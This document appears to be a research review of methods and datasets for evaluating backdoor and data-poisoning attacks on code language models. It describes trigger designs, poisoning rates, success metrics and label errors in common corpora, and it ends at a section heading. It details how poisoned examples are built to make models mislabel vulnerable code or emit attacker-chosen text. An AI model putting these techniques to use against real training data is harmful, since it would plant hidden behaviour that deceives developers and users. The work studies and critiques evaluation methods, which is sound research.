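# Datasets and Methods for Evaluating Backdoor Attacks on Code Language Models

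## What a backdoor test on a code model consists of

Code language models are neural networks that take source code as input, produce it as output, or both. Programmers use them to look for bugs, document and search existing code, and write new code. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour, learned in training, that appears only when the input contains a pattern that an attacker has chosen. This pattern is called the trigger, and the output the attacker wants is called the target. On other inputs, a backdoored model performs about as well as one without a backdoor, so ordinary quality tests can miss the backdoor, as *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) points out. Hussain, Rabin and colleagues (2024), in *Trojans in Large Language Models of Code*, use "trojan" and "backdoor" interchangeably, as do other authors.

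Researchers study the threat by planting backdoors in their own models and counting how often the trigger works. What counts as working depends on which of five kinds of task the model does. In classification, the model labels code according to whether a function contains a vulnerability (defect detection) or whether two pieces of code do the same thing (clone detection). In summarisation, it describes a function in plain language, or sometimes just predicts its name. In code search, it ranks pieces of code by how well they match a written query. In repair, it corrects a faulty function. In generation, it writes new code from a description or continues existing code.

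The experiments often use two models, CodeBERT (2020) and CodeT5 (2021). CodeBERT is an encoder, which turns code and text into numerical representations; for classification, researchers attach a small component that converts the representation into a label. CodeT5 pairs an encoder with a decoder, so it can also write text or code. Both were pretrained on a large general collection of code, and researchers fine-tune them by continuing the training on a smaller dataset for one task. Both are much smaller than the coding assistants of 2026, but *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (Lee, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) still uses CodeBERT as its victim model (the model that researchers train on poisoned data and then test), partly to keep its results comparable with earlier ones.

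### Backdoors and their neighbours

Backdoor attacks on code models follow earlier work in image recognition, where a small emblem on a stop sign might make a self-driving car misread it as a speed limit sign. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi (2020), in *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code*, were to their knowledge the first to study such attacks on code models.

A backdoor is easy to confuse with an adversarial example, which is an input that someone alters at test time so that an unpoisoned model gets it wrong. Renaming a variable can cause an error in an unpoisoned model that is fragile, and the same renaming can trigger a backdoor in a model whose training data tied the new name to a false answer. An experimenter can check for this difference in training by giving the same altered inputs to a model trained without poisoned data. If that model also changes its answer, at least part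 of the effect is ordinary fragility.

*Security of Language Models for Code*, a systematic review by Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024), lists among the backdoor attacks a study of models for compiled code in which no one had planted a backdoor. The researchers searched for instruction patterns that already misled normally trained models. Such patterns are a real weakness, but finding them shows little about what poisoned data can do.

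An attacker can also poison a model without a trigger, by filling its training set with insecure code so that it writes insecure code for everybody. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) uses "poisoning attack" only for this case and "backdoor attack" only for the case with a trigger. Most other authors use "data poisoning" for any tampering with training examples, and this report does the same.

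### What the attacker controls

A threat model sets out what the attacker knows and can do. In data poisoning, the attacker can only add or alter training examples before training begins, and has no control over the model's architecture or training settings. Code datasets draw heavily on public repositories, so the attacker needs no access to the developer's machines. In model poisoning, the attacker controls the training process or edits the model's weights directly, then releases the finished model for others to download.

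Of the 16 backdoor attack papers in the review by Chen and colleagues, 13 poison data and four poison models, with one paper doing both. These counts are not firm, because surveys can classify the same attack differently. The review puts an attack by Wan and colleagues under data poisoning, while *A Survey on Adversarial Machine Learning for Code Data* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) puts it under model poisoning at the fine-tuning stage.

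The share of training examples that are poisoned matters more for some attackers than for others. Someone who runs the training can poison as many examples as they like, so the share has little bearing on whether the attack is realistic. It matters a great deal for someone who can only contribute data. Yang and colleagues put the practical limit at 5% of the training set. Even that seems high, given the calculation by Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) in *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?* that poisoning 1% of a collection of about 500,000 Java functions means altering 5,000 of them.

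How well either threat model fits today's large commercial systems is disputed. *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding* (2026) argues that training-time attacks on these systems are hard to carry out because outsiders usually cannot reach the training data and pipelines. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs* assumes that an attacker could influence part of what developers collect from the public web, and it also considers fine-tuning data from external contractors. These points can both hold, because outsiders write much of the public web even if they cannot access the pipelines that collect it.

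### The formal description

Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi describe a backdoor as a pair of functions, and later papers have largely kept their scheme. Let x be an input, y its correct output and F the trained victim model. The trigger operation T turns x into a slightly different input T(x). For code, T should leave the program valid and its behaviour unchanged. The target operation r turns the correct output y into the output that the attacker wants. The backdoor succeeds on an input when

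F(T(x)) = r(y),

and its success rate is the probability of this over inputs from the task. (Where the trigger is something that an input already contains, such as a particular developer's name, T has nothing to do.)

A second condition is that F should behave normally on x itself. Ye, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models*, require the victim's average error on clean data to be about the same as an unpoisoned model's. They also ask for a success rate above some high threshold, for instance 0.9, and for poisoned examples that are hard for people and software to detect. The requirement on average error is weaker than "behaves normally" suggests, because two models can have the same average error and still disagree on many individual inputs.

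The target can be fixed or can depend on the input, in which case it is called dynamic. With a fixed target, r(y) is the same for every y. For example, every triggered function might get the label "safe". With a dynamic target, r modifies the correct answer. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi tried both on the task of predicting a method's name from its body. Their fixed target was "create entry", a name they picked at random, and their dynamic target was the correct name with "new" in front.

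Backdoors with a dynamic target proved much harder to plant than those with a fixed target. On Java code, with one of the paper's two model types and the same inserted statement, poisoning 1% of the data gave a 99.9% success rate for the fixed target. The dynamic target reached 29.2% with 5% poisoned data and 69.8% with 10%. On Python code, it stayed below 20% even with 10% poisoned data, which the paper attributes partly to the task being harder in that language. Success rates are therefore hard to interpret without knowing which type of target was used.

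Their dynamic experiment also departs slightly from their definition. The definition compares the output with r(y), the altered correct answer, but the experiment counted a success when the output was "new" followed by whatever the model predicted without the trigger. If a model predicts the wrong method name without the trigger, and adds "new" to that same wrong name with the trigger, the experiment counts a success even though the output doesn't match r(y).

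### One test from start to finish

Wang and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a short Java function that reverses a string and has the comment "Reverses the given string." The task is summarisation, so the model takes the code as input and should learn to output the comment.

A test begins with a corpus. One study used the Java part of CodeSearchNet, a public collection of functions and their comments from GitHub. Of the 496,688 Java examples, it used 10,000 for training by default, because that was enough for its models to match published quality scores, and another 10,000 for testing.

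The next step is to pick the training examples that will carry the backdoor. Wang and colleagues picked them at random, as most code studies do. Classification tasks restrict the choice. When the target label is "safe", Lee and colleagues pick only vulnerable functions, because a safe function already has that label.

The experimenters then add a line to the string-reversing function that begins `if (1 < 0)` and would print the word "Error". One is never less than zero, so the line never runs and the function still reverses strings. Such dead code is one of several kinds of trigger. The experimenters also replace the true comment with a false one, "This function is to load train data from the disk safely". A harmless sentence is enough for a test, because they only need to know whether the model reproduces it.

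Studies differ in how they put poisoned examples into the training set. Lee and colleagues replace the chosen examples with poisoned versions, so the training set stays the same size. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi add poisoned copies and keep the originals. To reach 5% poisoned data starting from 10,000 clean examples, replacement needs 500 poisoned examples and addition needs about 526, because addition also increases the total. The more interesting difference is that addition leaves two versions of the same function in the training set, one with the trigger and the false output and one with neither.

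Training then proceeds as usual. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned CodeT5, its successor CodeT5+ and a similar model, PLBART, for ten passes over the data. A test also needs the same models trained on clean data for comparison.

The experimenters then test the model twice. First, they insert the trigger into functions from outside the training set and count how often the false sentence appears. Second, they give the model functions without the trigger, count the false sentence again, and score the summaries for quality in the usual way. When Wang and colleagues poisoned ten of the 10,000 examples, the false sentence appeared for more than 80% of triggered functions in nearly every combination of model and trigger they tried.

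### The measurements

Four quantities describe a backdoor test. The poisoning rate is a property of the training set, and the other three come from the two rounds of testing.

- Poisoning rate = poisoned training examples ÷ all training examples
- Attack success rate (ASR) = triggered test inputs that yield the target ÷ all triggered test inputs
- False trigger rate (FTR) = test inputs without the trigger that yield the target ÷ all test inputs without the trigger
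- Clean performance = the model's ordinary task score on inputs without the trigger

Studies use different scores for different tasks. Wang and colleagues score summaries with BLEU-4, which measures how much the wording of the model's summary overlaps with that of a human one. Lee and colleagues use accuracy for defect detection, F1 (which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms) for clone detection, and CodeBLEU (a variant of BLEU for code) for repair.

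Suppose a defect detector is trained on 10,000 functions, 200 of which contain the trigger and are falsely labeled "safe". The test set has 500 vulnerable functions and 500 safe ones.

| Measurement | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning rate | 200 of 10,000 training functions | 2% |
| ASR | 450 of 500 vulnerable functions labelled "safe" with the trigger | 90% |
| FTR | 100 of 500 vulnerable functions labelled "safe" without it | 20% |
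| Clean performance | 400 vulnerable and 420 safe functions labelled correctly, of 1,000 | 82% accuracy |
| ASR on an unpoisoned model | 110 of 500 vulnerable functions labelled "safe" with the trigger | 22% |

The last row is the clean-model reference. A clean detector misses some vulnerabilities, and it still misses them when someone adds a meaningless line. So 22 points of the 90% in the second row would have been there without any attack, and the poisoning accounts for the other 68. Papers differ on whether and how their ASR formula adjusts for this.

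The 20% FTR in the table is mostly the detector's normal error and is little evidence that the backdoor activates by accident. The FTR excludes the 500 safe functions because "safe" is the right answer for them. Including them would raise it to 52% and make it meaningless.

Summarisation largely avoids the problem, which is one reason Wang and colleagues chose it. An unpoisoned model would almost never describe a string-reversing function as a loader of training data. If the target sentence appears once across their 10,000 clean test functions, the FTR is 0.01%, and the backdoor almost certainly caused that appearance.

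## The code corpora and their known faults

Researchers who test backdoors rarely collect their own code. They usually poison part of a public dataset built for training ordinary code models, so they inherit its errors. Six of these datasets, or corpora, come up repeatedly: CodeSearchNet, Devign, BigCloneBench, Bugs2Fix, CONCODE and the Java data released with the code2seq model.

Many papers also name CodeXGLUE (2021) as their dataset. According to Chen and colleagues, it repackages 14 existing datasets, including Devign and BigCloneBench, for ten tasks. Lee and colleagues took the data for all three of their tasks from it, as did Hussain, Rabin and Alipour (2023) for *TrojanedCM*, a public set of 72 clean and poisoned models for testing defences. In these papers, "Devign" means CodeXGLUE's copy, which is less than half the size of the original.

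| Corpus | Language | Task | One example | Size and usual split (training / validation / test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeSearchNet | Go, Java, JavaScript, PHP, Python, Ruby | Summarisation, code search | A function and its documentation | 2,326,976 documented functions, including 542,991 in Java and 503,502 in Python; 80% / 10% / 10% |
| Devign | C | Defect detection | A function marked vulnerable or not | 58,965 functions in the original; 21,854 / 2,732 / 2,732 in CodeXGLUE |
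| BigCloneBench | Java | Clone detection | Two functions marked as clones or not | 8,584,153 clone pairs and 279,032 other pairs in the public release; backdoor studies use far fewer |
| Bugs2Fix (small version) | Java | Repair | A faulty function and its corrected version | 46,680 / 5,835 / 5,835 |
| CONCODE | Java | Generation | An English description and the matching code | 100,000 / 2,000 / 2,000 |
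| code2seq data | Java | Name prediction | A method's body and its name | Several collections of different sizes |

Four of the six corpora needed no manual labelling. They use comments, corrected functions, descriptions and method names that programmers wrote for their own purposes, which is why these corpora could grow so large. Devign and BigCloneBench did need human judges, but the judges assessed whole code changes for Devign and single functions for BigCloneBench, which are not what the labels now describe. Most of the known problems with these two corpora come from that mismatch.

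CodeSearchNet is the largest of the corpora that include text. In *CodeSearchNet Challenge*, Husain, Wu and colleagues (2019) collected functions from public GitHub projects used by at least one other project, and paired each function with the first paragraph of its documentation. They dropped functions shorter than three lines, documentation shorter than three tokens (roughly, words), constructors, and any function with "test" in its name. Expert labelling on this scale would have cost too much, so they settled for "a proxy dataset of lower quality". For code search, the documentation stands in for a written query.

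### Which corpora backdoor studies use

Chen and colleagues list the datasets used in the 68 papers they reviewed on adversarial examples and backdoors. They name CodeSearchNet, CodeXGLUE and the code2seq data as the common choices for backdoor research.

Their table supports this for CodeSearchNet. At least six of the 12 studies listed for that dataset concern backdoors. Five are attack papers: one by Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi, one by Wan and colleagues, BadCode (which hides triggers in variable and function names), AFRAIDOOR (which fits the trigger to each input) and a multi-target attack by Li and colleagues. The sixth is DeCE, a defence.

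The case for code2seq is much weaker, because at least three of the five studies in that row are about adversarial examples. The name may have caused some confusion, since it refers to both a model and the data, and Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi attacked the model. The table lists their work only under the Python part of CodeSearchNet, although they also ran experiments on Java.

The table lists two backdoor papers for Devign: an attack and detection study by another Li and colleagues, and a defence called OSEQL. Both papers also appear under BigCloneBench. CONCODE and Bugs2Fix have no rows of their own. Counting CodeXGLUE as a separate dataset therefore hides some corpora and counts others twice.

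The row for Devign also wrongly gives the language as Java and links to Defects4J, a separate collection of Java bugs. *Devign* (Zhou, Siow and colleagues, 2019) took its functions from four large C projects: the Linux kernel, QEMU, Wireshark and FFmpeg. The review's text describes them correctly, but anyone who follows the link in the table will download the wrong data.

The review's entry for BigCloneBench is out of date. It describes ten kinds of functionality and six million clone pairs, which matches the first version from 2014, but later versions have 43 kinds and more than eight million pairs. This doesn't affect the review's account of how attacks and defences work, but its table is a poor basis for counting which papers used which datasets.

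### One name, several datasets

Two papers can use the same corpus but train on different subsets of it. For clone detection, Hussain and colleagues used 100,000 training pairs from BigCloneBench, with 12,500 each for validation and testing. Lee and colleagues used 80,000, with 10,000 each for validation and testing, to keep computation manageable. Both are around 1% of the public release.

CodeSearchNet's Java part varies more in size. The original paper reports 542,991 documented Java functions, while Wang and colleagues started from 496,688, possibly because of later filtering. They trained on 10,000 by default and on up to 300,000 when testing the effect of dataset size, and they also report a result for 454,451. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the smallest of these training sets contains ten poisoned examples and the largest about 454.

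The Devign paper reports results on four projects, but Zhou and colleagues made only two of the datasets public. CodeXGLUE's copy has 27,318 functions. Chen and colleagues mistakenly combine a description of all four projects with the sizes of this smaller copy.

Even a corpus's programming language can be unclear. The TrojanedCM paper gives CONCODE's language as C in its list of contributions and as Java everywhere else. Its examples are in Java.

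These differences would do little harm if every paper published the exact examples it used. Readers can't tell which examples are in a training set from a corpus name and a percentage alone.

### Devign's labels come from commits

A commit is a recorded change to a project's code, usually with a short message. Zhou and colleagues searched the four projects for commits whose messages contained security-related words. Four security researchers then decided whether each commit fixed a vulnerability. Zhou and colleagues took the pre-change version of every function that a commit had changed and gave it the commit's label.

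This labelling was more careful than earlier work, which had relied on artificial code or on automatic analysis tools with many false alarms. Labelling the 48,687 commits and cross-checking them in a second round took 600 hours in total, or about 44 seconds per commit. The paper gives no rate of agreement between the labellers.

The last step also introduces errors. A commit that fixes an overflow in one function may also tidy up a second function that was not vulnerable, and both then count as vulnerable. The label "not vulnerable" means only that a particular commit did not fix a vulnerability, so the function may still contain one that nobody had noticed.

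Models predict the labels poorly. Lee and colleagues report that an unpoisoned CodeBERT classifies 63.1% of Devign's test functions correctly. Always answering "not vulnerable" would score about 53% if CodeXGLUE's copy has the same class balance as the original. Wrong labels could explain part of this poor result, but so could the difficulty of the task. Some vulnerabilities depend on how a program runs or what its designers intended, and nobody could find those by reading one function.

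Wrong labels in the test set can inflate the attack success rate (ASR). Suppose that 50 of 500 triggered functions labelled vulnerable are in fact safe, and the model classifies all 50 as safe. Those correct answers count as successful attacks and add ten percentage points to the ASR. Lee and colleagues found that unpoisoned models classified between 51% and 63% of triggered "vulnerable" functions as safe, depending on the trigger. Label errors account for an unknown share of those results. Subtracting the unpoisoned model's rate from the poisoned model's ASR removes much of their effect.

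Subtraction cannot correct for the effect of label errors on training. When a safe function is mislabeled "vulnerable", an experimenter who adds a trigger and changes the label to "safe" makes the label correct. The model could then learn the label from the code itself and rely less on the trigger. Lee and colleagues cite a similar finding from attacks that leave labels unchanged, where models relied less on the trigger when an example's own features were strong. Label errors in the training set may therefore make a backdoor look weaker, while errors in the test set make it look stronger. Nobody appears to have measured either effect by repeating an attack with corrected labels.

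Devign also has an unrealistic class balance, with about 47% of its functions vulnerable, far more than in ordinary software. When Zhou and colleagues reduced the share in their test data to 10%, their own detector's F1 score on the four projects together fell from 73 to 27. The balance doesn't affect ASR, which is measured only on vulnerable functions, but reports that clean performance held up on Devign apply only to this unrealistic mix of code.

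### BigCloneBench's pairs went unchecked

BigCloneBench was created to measure how many copied functions a traditional clone detector finds. *How the Misuse of a Dataset Harmed Semantic Clone Detection* (Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul, 2025) reconstructs how it was built.

The builders chose 43 common tasks, such as "Copy File", and assembled about 100 model functions that perform them. They then searched some 25,000 Java projects for other functions that might do the same. Judges marked whether each candidate performed the task, and they could accept a function that also did unrelated things. A single judge decided 88% of cases. A program then labelled every pair of accepted functions for the same task as clones, without anyone looking at the pairs.

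One wrongly accepted function creates many wrong clone pairs, because the dataset pairs every function accepted for a task with all the others. The 3,084 functions accepted for "Copy File" and their six model functions yield 4,772,505 clone pairs, more than half the dataset. One of these functions uploads a file to a server. Judges accepted it for both "Copy File" and "Connect to FTP Server", so it is labeled a clone of thousands of functions that have little to do with servers.

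About 95% of the clone pairs are in the category with the least textual similarity, where the two functions share less than half their lines or tokens. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul sampled 406 of these pairs, covering all 43 tasks, and each independently judged whether the two functions in every pair had the same main purpose. They disagreed on 42 pairs and settled those by discussion. They accepted 27 of the 406 as clones. After weighting the tasks by size, they estimate that 93.9% of such pairs have the wrong label, with a 95% confidence interval from 91.5% to 96.2%.

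That figure depends on the definition. Someone who thinks two functions are clones if they share any task would accept many more pairs. The two judges also wrote the paper, and had already criticised the dataset in 2022. But counting all 42 disagreements as real clones still leaves 84.4% mislabelled. Both judges also found that 219 of the 779 functions in the sample did not perform the named task at all. For example, one function labelled "Transpose a Matrix" computes distances between points, and another generates a random graph.

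Both Hussain and colleagues and Lee and colleagues attack clone detection by adding a trigger to a pair labelled "clone" and changing the label to "not a clone". If the estimate carries over to the subsets they used, the changed label is correct for roughly nine pairs in ten.

The ASR still shows that the trigger changed the output. Lee and colleagues' unpoisoned model answered "not a clone" for only about 8% of the triggered clone pairs, so it had learned to recognize what the dataset labels as clones, whether or not those labels are correct. Several of their poisoned models gave that answer for over 90% of the pairs. The experiment cannot show that an attacker could make a model overlook copied code, because few of the test pairs are copied code. Reporting the ASR separately for nearly identical pairs, whose labels Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul regard as sound, would be an easy way to find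 out.

Clean performance is harder to measure reliably. In the public release, 97% of the labelled pairs are clones, so a program that labels every pair a clone gets an F1 score of 98.4%. Every non-clone pair also includes one of the model functions, while only 0.5% of the clone pairs do, so a classifier could score almost perfectly by memorising about 100 functions.

Backdoor studies use versions of BigCloneBench that have been filtered further, and these shortcuts may no longer work on them. Lee and colleagues' unpoisoned CodeBERT has an F1 score of 90.7%, lower than a constant answer would score on the full release, which suggests that their subset has a different balance of clones and non-clones. Still, Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul cite a study by Yu and others (2022) in which a simple linear model did well on BigCloneBench by matching identifier names. An unchanged F1 score after poisoning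 is therefore weak evidence that the model can still recognise clones as well as before.

Reliance on names does not seem to spoil tests of identifier triggers, even though renaming could confuse a model that depends on names. When Lee and colleagues renamed a function in each test pair, the unpoisoned model classified 8.0% of the clone pairs as non-clones, about the same as with triggers that add a line of dead code.

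Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul estimate that the wrong labels in BigCloneBench could affect the results of 128 of 179 papers that use it. They present this as a threat to the evidence as a whole and do not judge individual papers. No one has measured how much the errors change the success of a backdoor attack.

### CodeSearchNet's comments are noisy

Husain and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell how accurately each piece of documentation in their corpus describes its function, and that some comments are out of date and some are not in English. They also note that the documentation differs from search queries. Whoever writes a function often writes its comment at the same time, using the same vocabulary, whereas someone searching may not know those words.

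The paper gives no figure for the share of wrong comments. Its 4,026 expert ratings measure how well search results match 99 real queries, not whether the comments are accurate. The experts agreed only moderately with each other (a Cohen's kappa of 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

For summarisation, noisy comments should have little effect on the ASR, because a wrong or outdated comment would almost never contain the attacker's sentence. They have more effect on the BLEU-4 score for clean inputs, because a model that describes a function correctly loses points when the original comment is wrong. This makes a small drop in BLEU-4 after poisoning hard to interpret.

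Noise also makes poisoned examples harder to spot, because CodeSearchNet already contains functions whose comments don't match them. A defence that looks for mismatches will flag some of these unpoisoned examples, and an experimenter will count them as false alarms even though the mismatches are real. Mislabelled functions in Devign cause the same problem.

There is evidence that documentation is a poor substitute for real queries in code search. Husain and colleagues trained several models on documentation. When they also used documentation as the test queries, the most powerful model ranked first, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.70 (1 means the right function always comes top), against 0.62 for a much simpler model that ignores word order. On the 99 real queries, the simpler model ranked first. The ranking of attacks might change in the same way. Nobody appears to have checked whether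 a search backdoor that works on documentation works equally well on real queries.

Another fault is that the test accepts only one right answer per query, even though several functions may do what the comment describes. No figure exists for how often this happens in CodeSearchNet. According to Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul, Gong and others (2026) found that in CoSQA+, a different code search dataset, 36.7% of the code snippets that answer at least one query also answer another. A backdoored model that ranks a different but suitable function higher would then seem to do more damage than it does.

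### Repeated code

Programmers often copy code, so the same function can easily end up in both the training and the test data. A model can then reproduce a memorised answer, which makes its score a weaker measure of how it would handle new code. In a backdoor test, if a test function has a near-duplicate among the poisoned training examples, the model may give the attacker's output with or without the trigger, because it has memorised that example. That would raise both the ASR and the false trigger rate. A near-duplicate among the clean training examples would lower both, because the model has already learned the correct answer for that code.

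CodeSearchNet is the best protected of the three main corpora against duplicates. Husain and colleagues used methods from Allamanis and from Lopes and colleagues to remove exact and near duplicates before splitting the data. They also advise everyone to use the same split.

CodeSearchNet is so widely used that it also overlaps with models' pretraining data. Hussain and colleagues note that CodeBERT, CodeT5 and CodeT5+ were all pretrained on it. When researchers fine-tune one of these models on poisoned CodeSearchNet functions, the model may already have been trained on clean versions of both those functions and the test functions. This applies to two of the three models that Wang and colleagues tested. If a model has memorized the true comments, a backdoor has to override them, and the ASR could be lower than on unfamiliar code, but this too is untested.

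BigCloneBench reuses functions across pairs by design. The public release builds more than eight million clone pairs from fewer than 15,000 accepted functions, so each function appears in over 1,100 pairs on average. Splitting the pairs at random will put the same functions on both sides of the split. Even the reduced version that Lee and colleagues used must repeat many functions, because its 100,000 pairs have 200,000 positions and the whole release contains only about 76,000 functions. Keeping each function on one side of the split would prevent the overlap but would require discarding many pairs.

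Devign can contain repeats for a different reason. Zhou and colleagues saved each function as it stood before a commit, so if two commits changed the same function, it can enter the dataset twice in slightly different versions, perhaps with opposite labels. They describe no step for removing such near-copies, and they split their data at random. Experimenters could remove the near-copies before poisoning the data. They could also easily report the ASR separately for test functions with and without a close match in the training data, which would show how much repetition matters.

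### The case for using these corpora

Researchers keep using these corpora despite their many faults because the data are public and familiar. Anyone can repeat an experiment or compare a new method with older ones, at least where the subsets match. CodeXGLUE helps by supplying everyone with the same files and splits.

They also take little compute to train on, which matters because backdoor research needs many training runs. On Devign, Lee and colleagues poisoned a randomly chosen 0.5% of the data with one dead-code trigger. The average ASR over five runs was 92.9%, with a standard deviation of 12 points, so a single run could easily have been misleading. Repeating every combination of trigger, poisoning rate and method three to five times is practical with 21,854 short functions. With the 80,000 pairs from BigCloneBench, it took so much compute that Lee and colleagues had to leave out two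 of the methods they wanted to compare. Hussain and colleagues estimate that their ready-made models will save other researchers more than 200 hours of GPU time.

Faulty labels are still usable in a backdoor test, which is a better reason to use these corpora than convenience. The test measures whether training can tie a pattern to an output, so the labels only need to be consistent enough for a model to learn. Most label errors affect the poisoned and the unpoisoned model alike, so the difference between them still shows what the poisoning did. This argument works well for summarisation, where the attacker's sentence has nothing to do with the quality of the comments. It works less well when a paper claims that an attacker could hide vulnerabilities or copied code, because the labels must then correctly identify vulnerable or copied code.

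Better labels are available for clone detection with little extra effort. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul compared BigCloneBench with six datasets designed for judging whether programs do the same thing. They used seven embedding models, which turn code into numerical representations, and checked whether pairs labelled as clones had more similar representations than other pairs. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement ranged from 0.73 to 0.81 for a balanced version of BigCloneBench and was at least 0.93 for the other six datasets. This gap fits what Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul found by hand, though on its own it would not prove that BigCloneBench's labels are wrong, since its pairs might be harder.

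Several of the six come from programming contests, where many people solve the same problem. One of these, POJ, has 500 programs for each of 104 problems. Two solutions to the same problem perform the same task, so the labels are far more reliable, but contest programs are less like the code in ordinary software projects. CodeXGLUE already includes POJ, so a backdoor study could easily add it. Few seem to have done so. Of the five studies that Chen and colleagues list for POJ, at least four are about adversarial examples.

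## How triggers are put into code

After choosing a corpus, researchers need a trigger, which is a change that a program can make to thousands of functions and a model can learn to recognise. Random changes usually break code. In *Poison Attack and Defense on Deep Source Code Processing Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2022) inserted the meaningless word "cf", a trigger borrowed from research on ordinary text, at random positions in functions. None of the 500 results they checked was valid code.

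A good trigger leaves the code valid and its behaviour unchanged. It should also be rare in ordinary code, so that users do not activate the backdoor by accident.

### Six kinds of trigger

The table gives an example of each kind. None of the examples contains a vulnerability.

| Kind of trigger | Example | Same in every poisoned function | Different in each function | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
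| Fixed dead code | `if random() < 0: print("fail")` | The whole statement | Nothing | Start of the function |
| Dead code from a grammar | `while sqrt(0.41) > 58.20: print("alert")` | The general form | Function, numbers and message | Start of the function |
| Changed identifier | `function()` becomes `function_aux()` | The suffix | The name that receives it | Function name or a variable |
| Input-specific identifier | Names generated separately for each function | The method of generating names | The names | Identifiers |
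| Text from a language model | `mDbHelper.createAccount();` | The model that writes the text | The text | After a random statement |
| Equivalent rewriting | `i++` becomes `i = i + 1` | The coding style | The code around it | Wherever the construct occurs |

The fixed statement in the table comes from Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi. CodePoisoner, the set of triggers that Li and colleagues designed, includes unused variable declarations such as `int ret_Val_;`. Their tool converts the function into a syntax tree, which represents the program's structure. It then picks a statement at random and adds the declaration after it. Some dead code works in only one language. An attack by Wan and colleagues adds Python logging code that begins with an import statement. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Backdooring Neural Code Search* that Java does not allow imports inside a function.

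Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi also drew dead code at random from a grammar, a set of rules for building statements. Each statement starts with `if` or `while`. Its condition compares a random number or the result of a mathematical function, such as a sine or square root, with a number between −100 and 100, and is always false. Its body prints a message or raises an error. The grammar allows tens of millions of conditions, so two poisoned functions rarely contain the same statement and the model has to learn the general form. The researchers were surprised that these varied statements worked almost as well as a fixed one.

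BadCode, the attack by Sun and colleagues, adds a short suffix to the name of either the function or its least-used variable, chosen at random. For searches containing the word "file", for example, the suffix can be `rb`. One version always uses the same suffix, and another picks from a set of five. CodePoisoner instead replaces the whole name, so every poisoned method might be renamed `testo_init`.

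AFRAIDOOR (2024) renames identifiers differently in each function. According to Ye and colleagues, it creates the new names with adversarial perturbations, which are small changes optimised to influence a model. Because these changes could also affect a model without a backdoor, comparison with a clean model is especially important. Hussain and colleagues group AFRAIDOOR with triggers that a machine-learning model generates.

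For the fifth kind of trigger, Li and colleagues used CodeGPT, a small code-writing model. They gave it a function's code up to a random statement, inserted its continuation there, and sampled again when the result was not valid. The inserted snippets have no text in common, so the victim model has to learn CodeGPT's typical style.

Ye and colleagues replace a common way of writing something with a rarer equivalent, rather than inserting code. They list 25 such patterns in nine groups that cover naming, variables and loops, and a trigger can combine two patterns. Their tool uses tree-sitter, which builds syntax trees for many languages, to find and rewrite every suitable construct in a function. They contrast their method with attacks that change identifiers, but one of the nine groups is naming style, such as starting names with an underscore. A pattern only works in functions that contain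 a suitable construct, so a function without a loop cannot carry a loop pattern.

### Checking validity and behaviour

Li and colleagues checked 500 examples of each CodePoisoner trigger and report that all of them were "compilable", but they tested only whether tree-sitter could parse the code. A parser checks only grammar, while a compiler also checks that names are defined and types match. One of their triggers, `assertTrue(1 >= 0);`, parses in any Java method but normally compiles only if the file imports a testing library. Their illustration of an attack on defect detection even adds `int ret_val_ = 1726`, a C-style declaration, to a Python function, where it is a syntax error.

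Researchers disagree about whether a trigger must leave the program's behaviour unchanged. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi require this, as do Ye and colleagues. Li and colleagues do not, because nobody runs training examples and defenders have no practical way to check how those examples behave. That is reasonable for training data but less convincing for test inputs. In Li and colleagues' own scenario, an attacker adds the trigger to a defective program so that it passes inspection and enters a real project, where someone will probably notice if the trigger stops the program from working.

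Some CodePoisoner triggers change the program's behaviour. The CodeGPT snippet in the table would create an account if it ran. Another trigger replaces a randomly chosen number with a fixed expression such as `(4+6)*2`, which changes the value unless the original number was 20. Ye and colleagues list this trigger among those that preserve behaviour, but the number replaced in their example is 20, so the value stays the same.

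Dead code can still change how a program behaves. In `if random() < 0: print("fail")`, the print command never runs, but Python still evaluates the condition. If the file has not imported `random`, the function will crash at that line. Otherwise, the call uses up one random number, which can change the results of a program that relies on a fixed random sequence.

Rewriting existing code can also change what a program does. `i++` and `i = i + 1` are interchangeable as standalone statements, but not inside a larger expression that uses the old value of `i`. A `for` loop usually converts cleanly into a `while` loop, but if it contains a `continue` statement, the new loop can skip the step that advances the counter. Ye and colleagues also treat fixed and dynamically allocated arrays in C as equivalent, although the program has to free the memory used by dynamically allocated ones. They describe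 one safeguard, which is to leave preprocessor macros (shorthand that expands into other code) unchanged. A careful tool could handle the other cases, but the only convincing check would be to run the code before and after the rewrite.

### Functions without their projects

The corpora make that check difficult because they store single functions without the imports, type definitions and other functions they depend on. *Securing Code Understanding* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a Devign function that sets up a device in QEMU. The function uses types and macros from other QEMU files, so it would not compile on its own. A Python function can load without the rest of its project, but it will still fail when it reaches a missing import.

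No one seems to have published a count of how many functions in these corpora compile or run by themselves. Until someone does, "preserves behaviour" describes what a researcher designed a trigger to do, not a test result. The programming-contest solutions in POJ would be easier to test because they are whole programs that read an input and print an answer.

The missing context can also hide mistakes in renaming. In the QEMU example, Chen and colleagues (2025) rename a field of a data structure. Another file defines that field, so renaming it in one function would stop QEMU from compiling. In a Python example, they change what the program sends by replacing the string `'id'` with `'jupyter_eid'` in a function's outgoing arguments. Even an ordinary function rename is safe only if every caller changes too, and the callers are usually outside the dataset.

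### Triggers beyond the length limit

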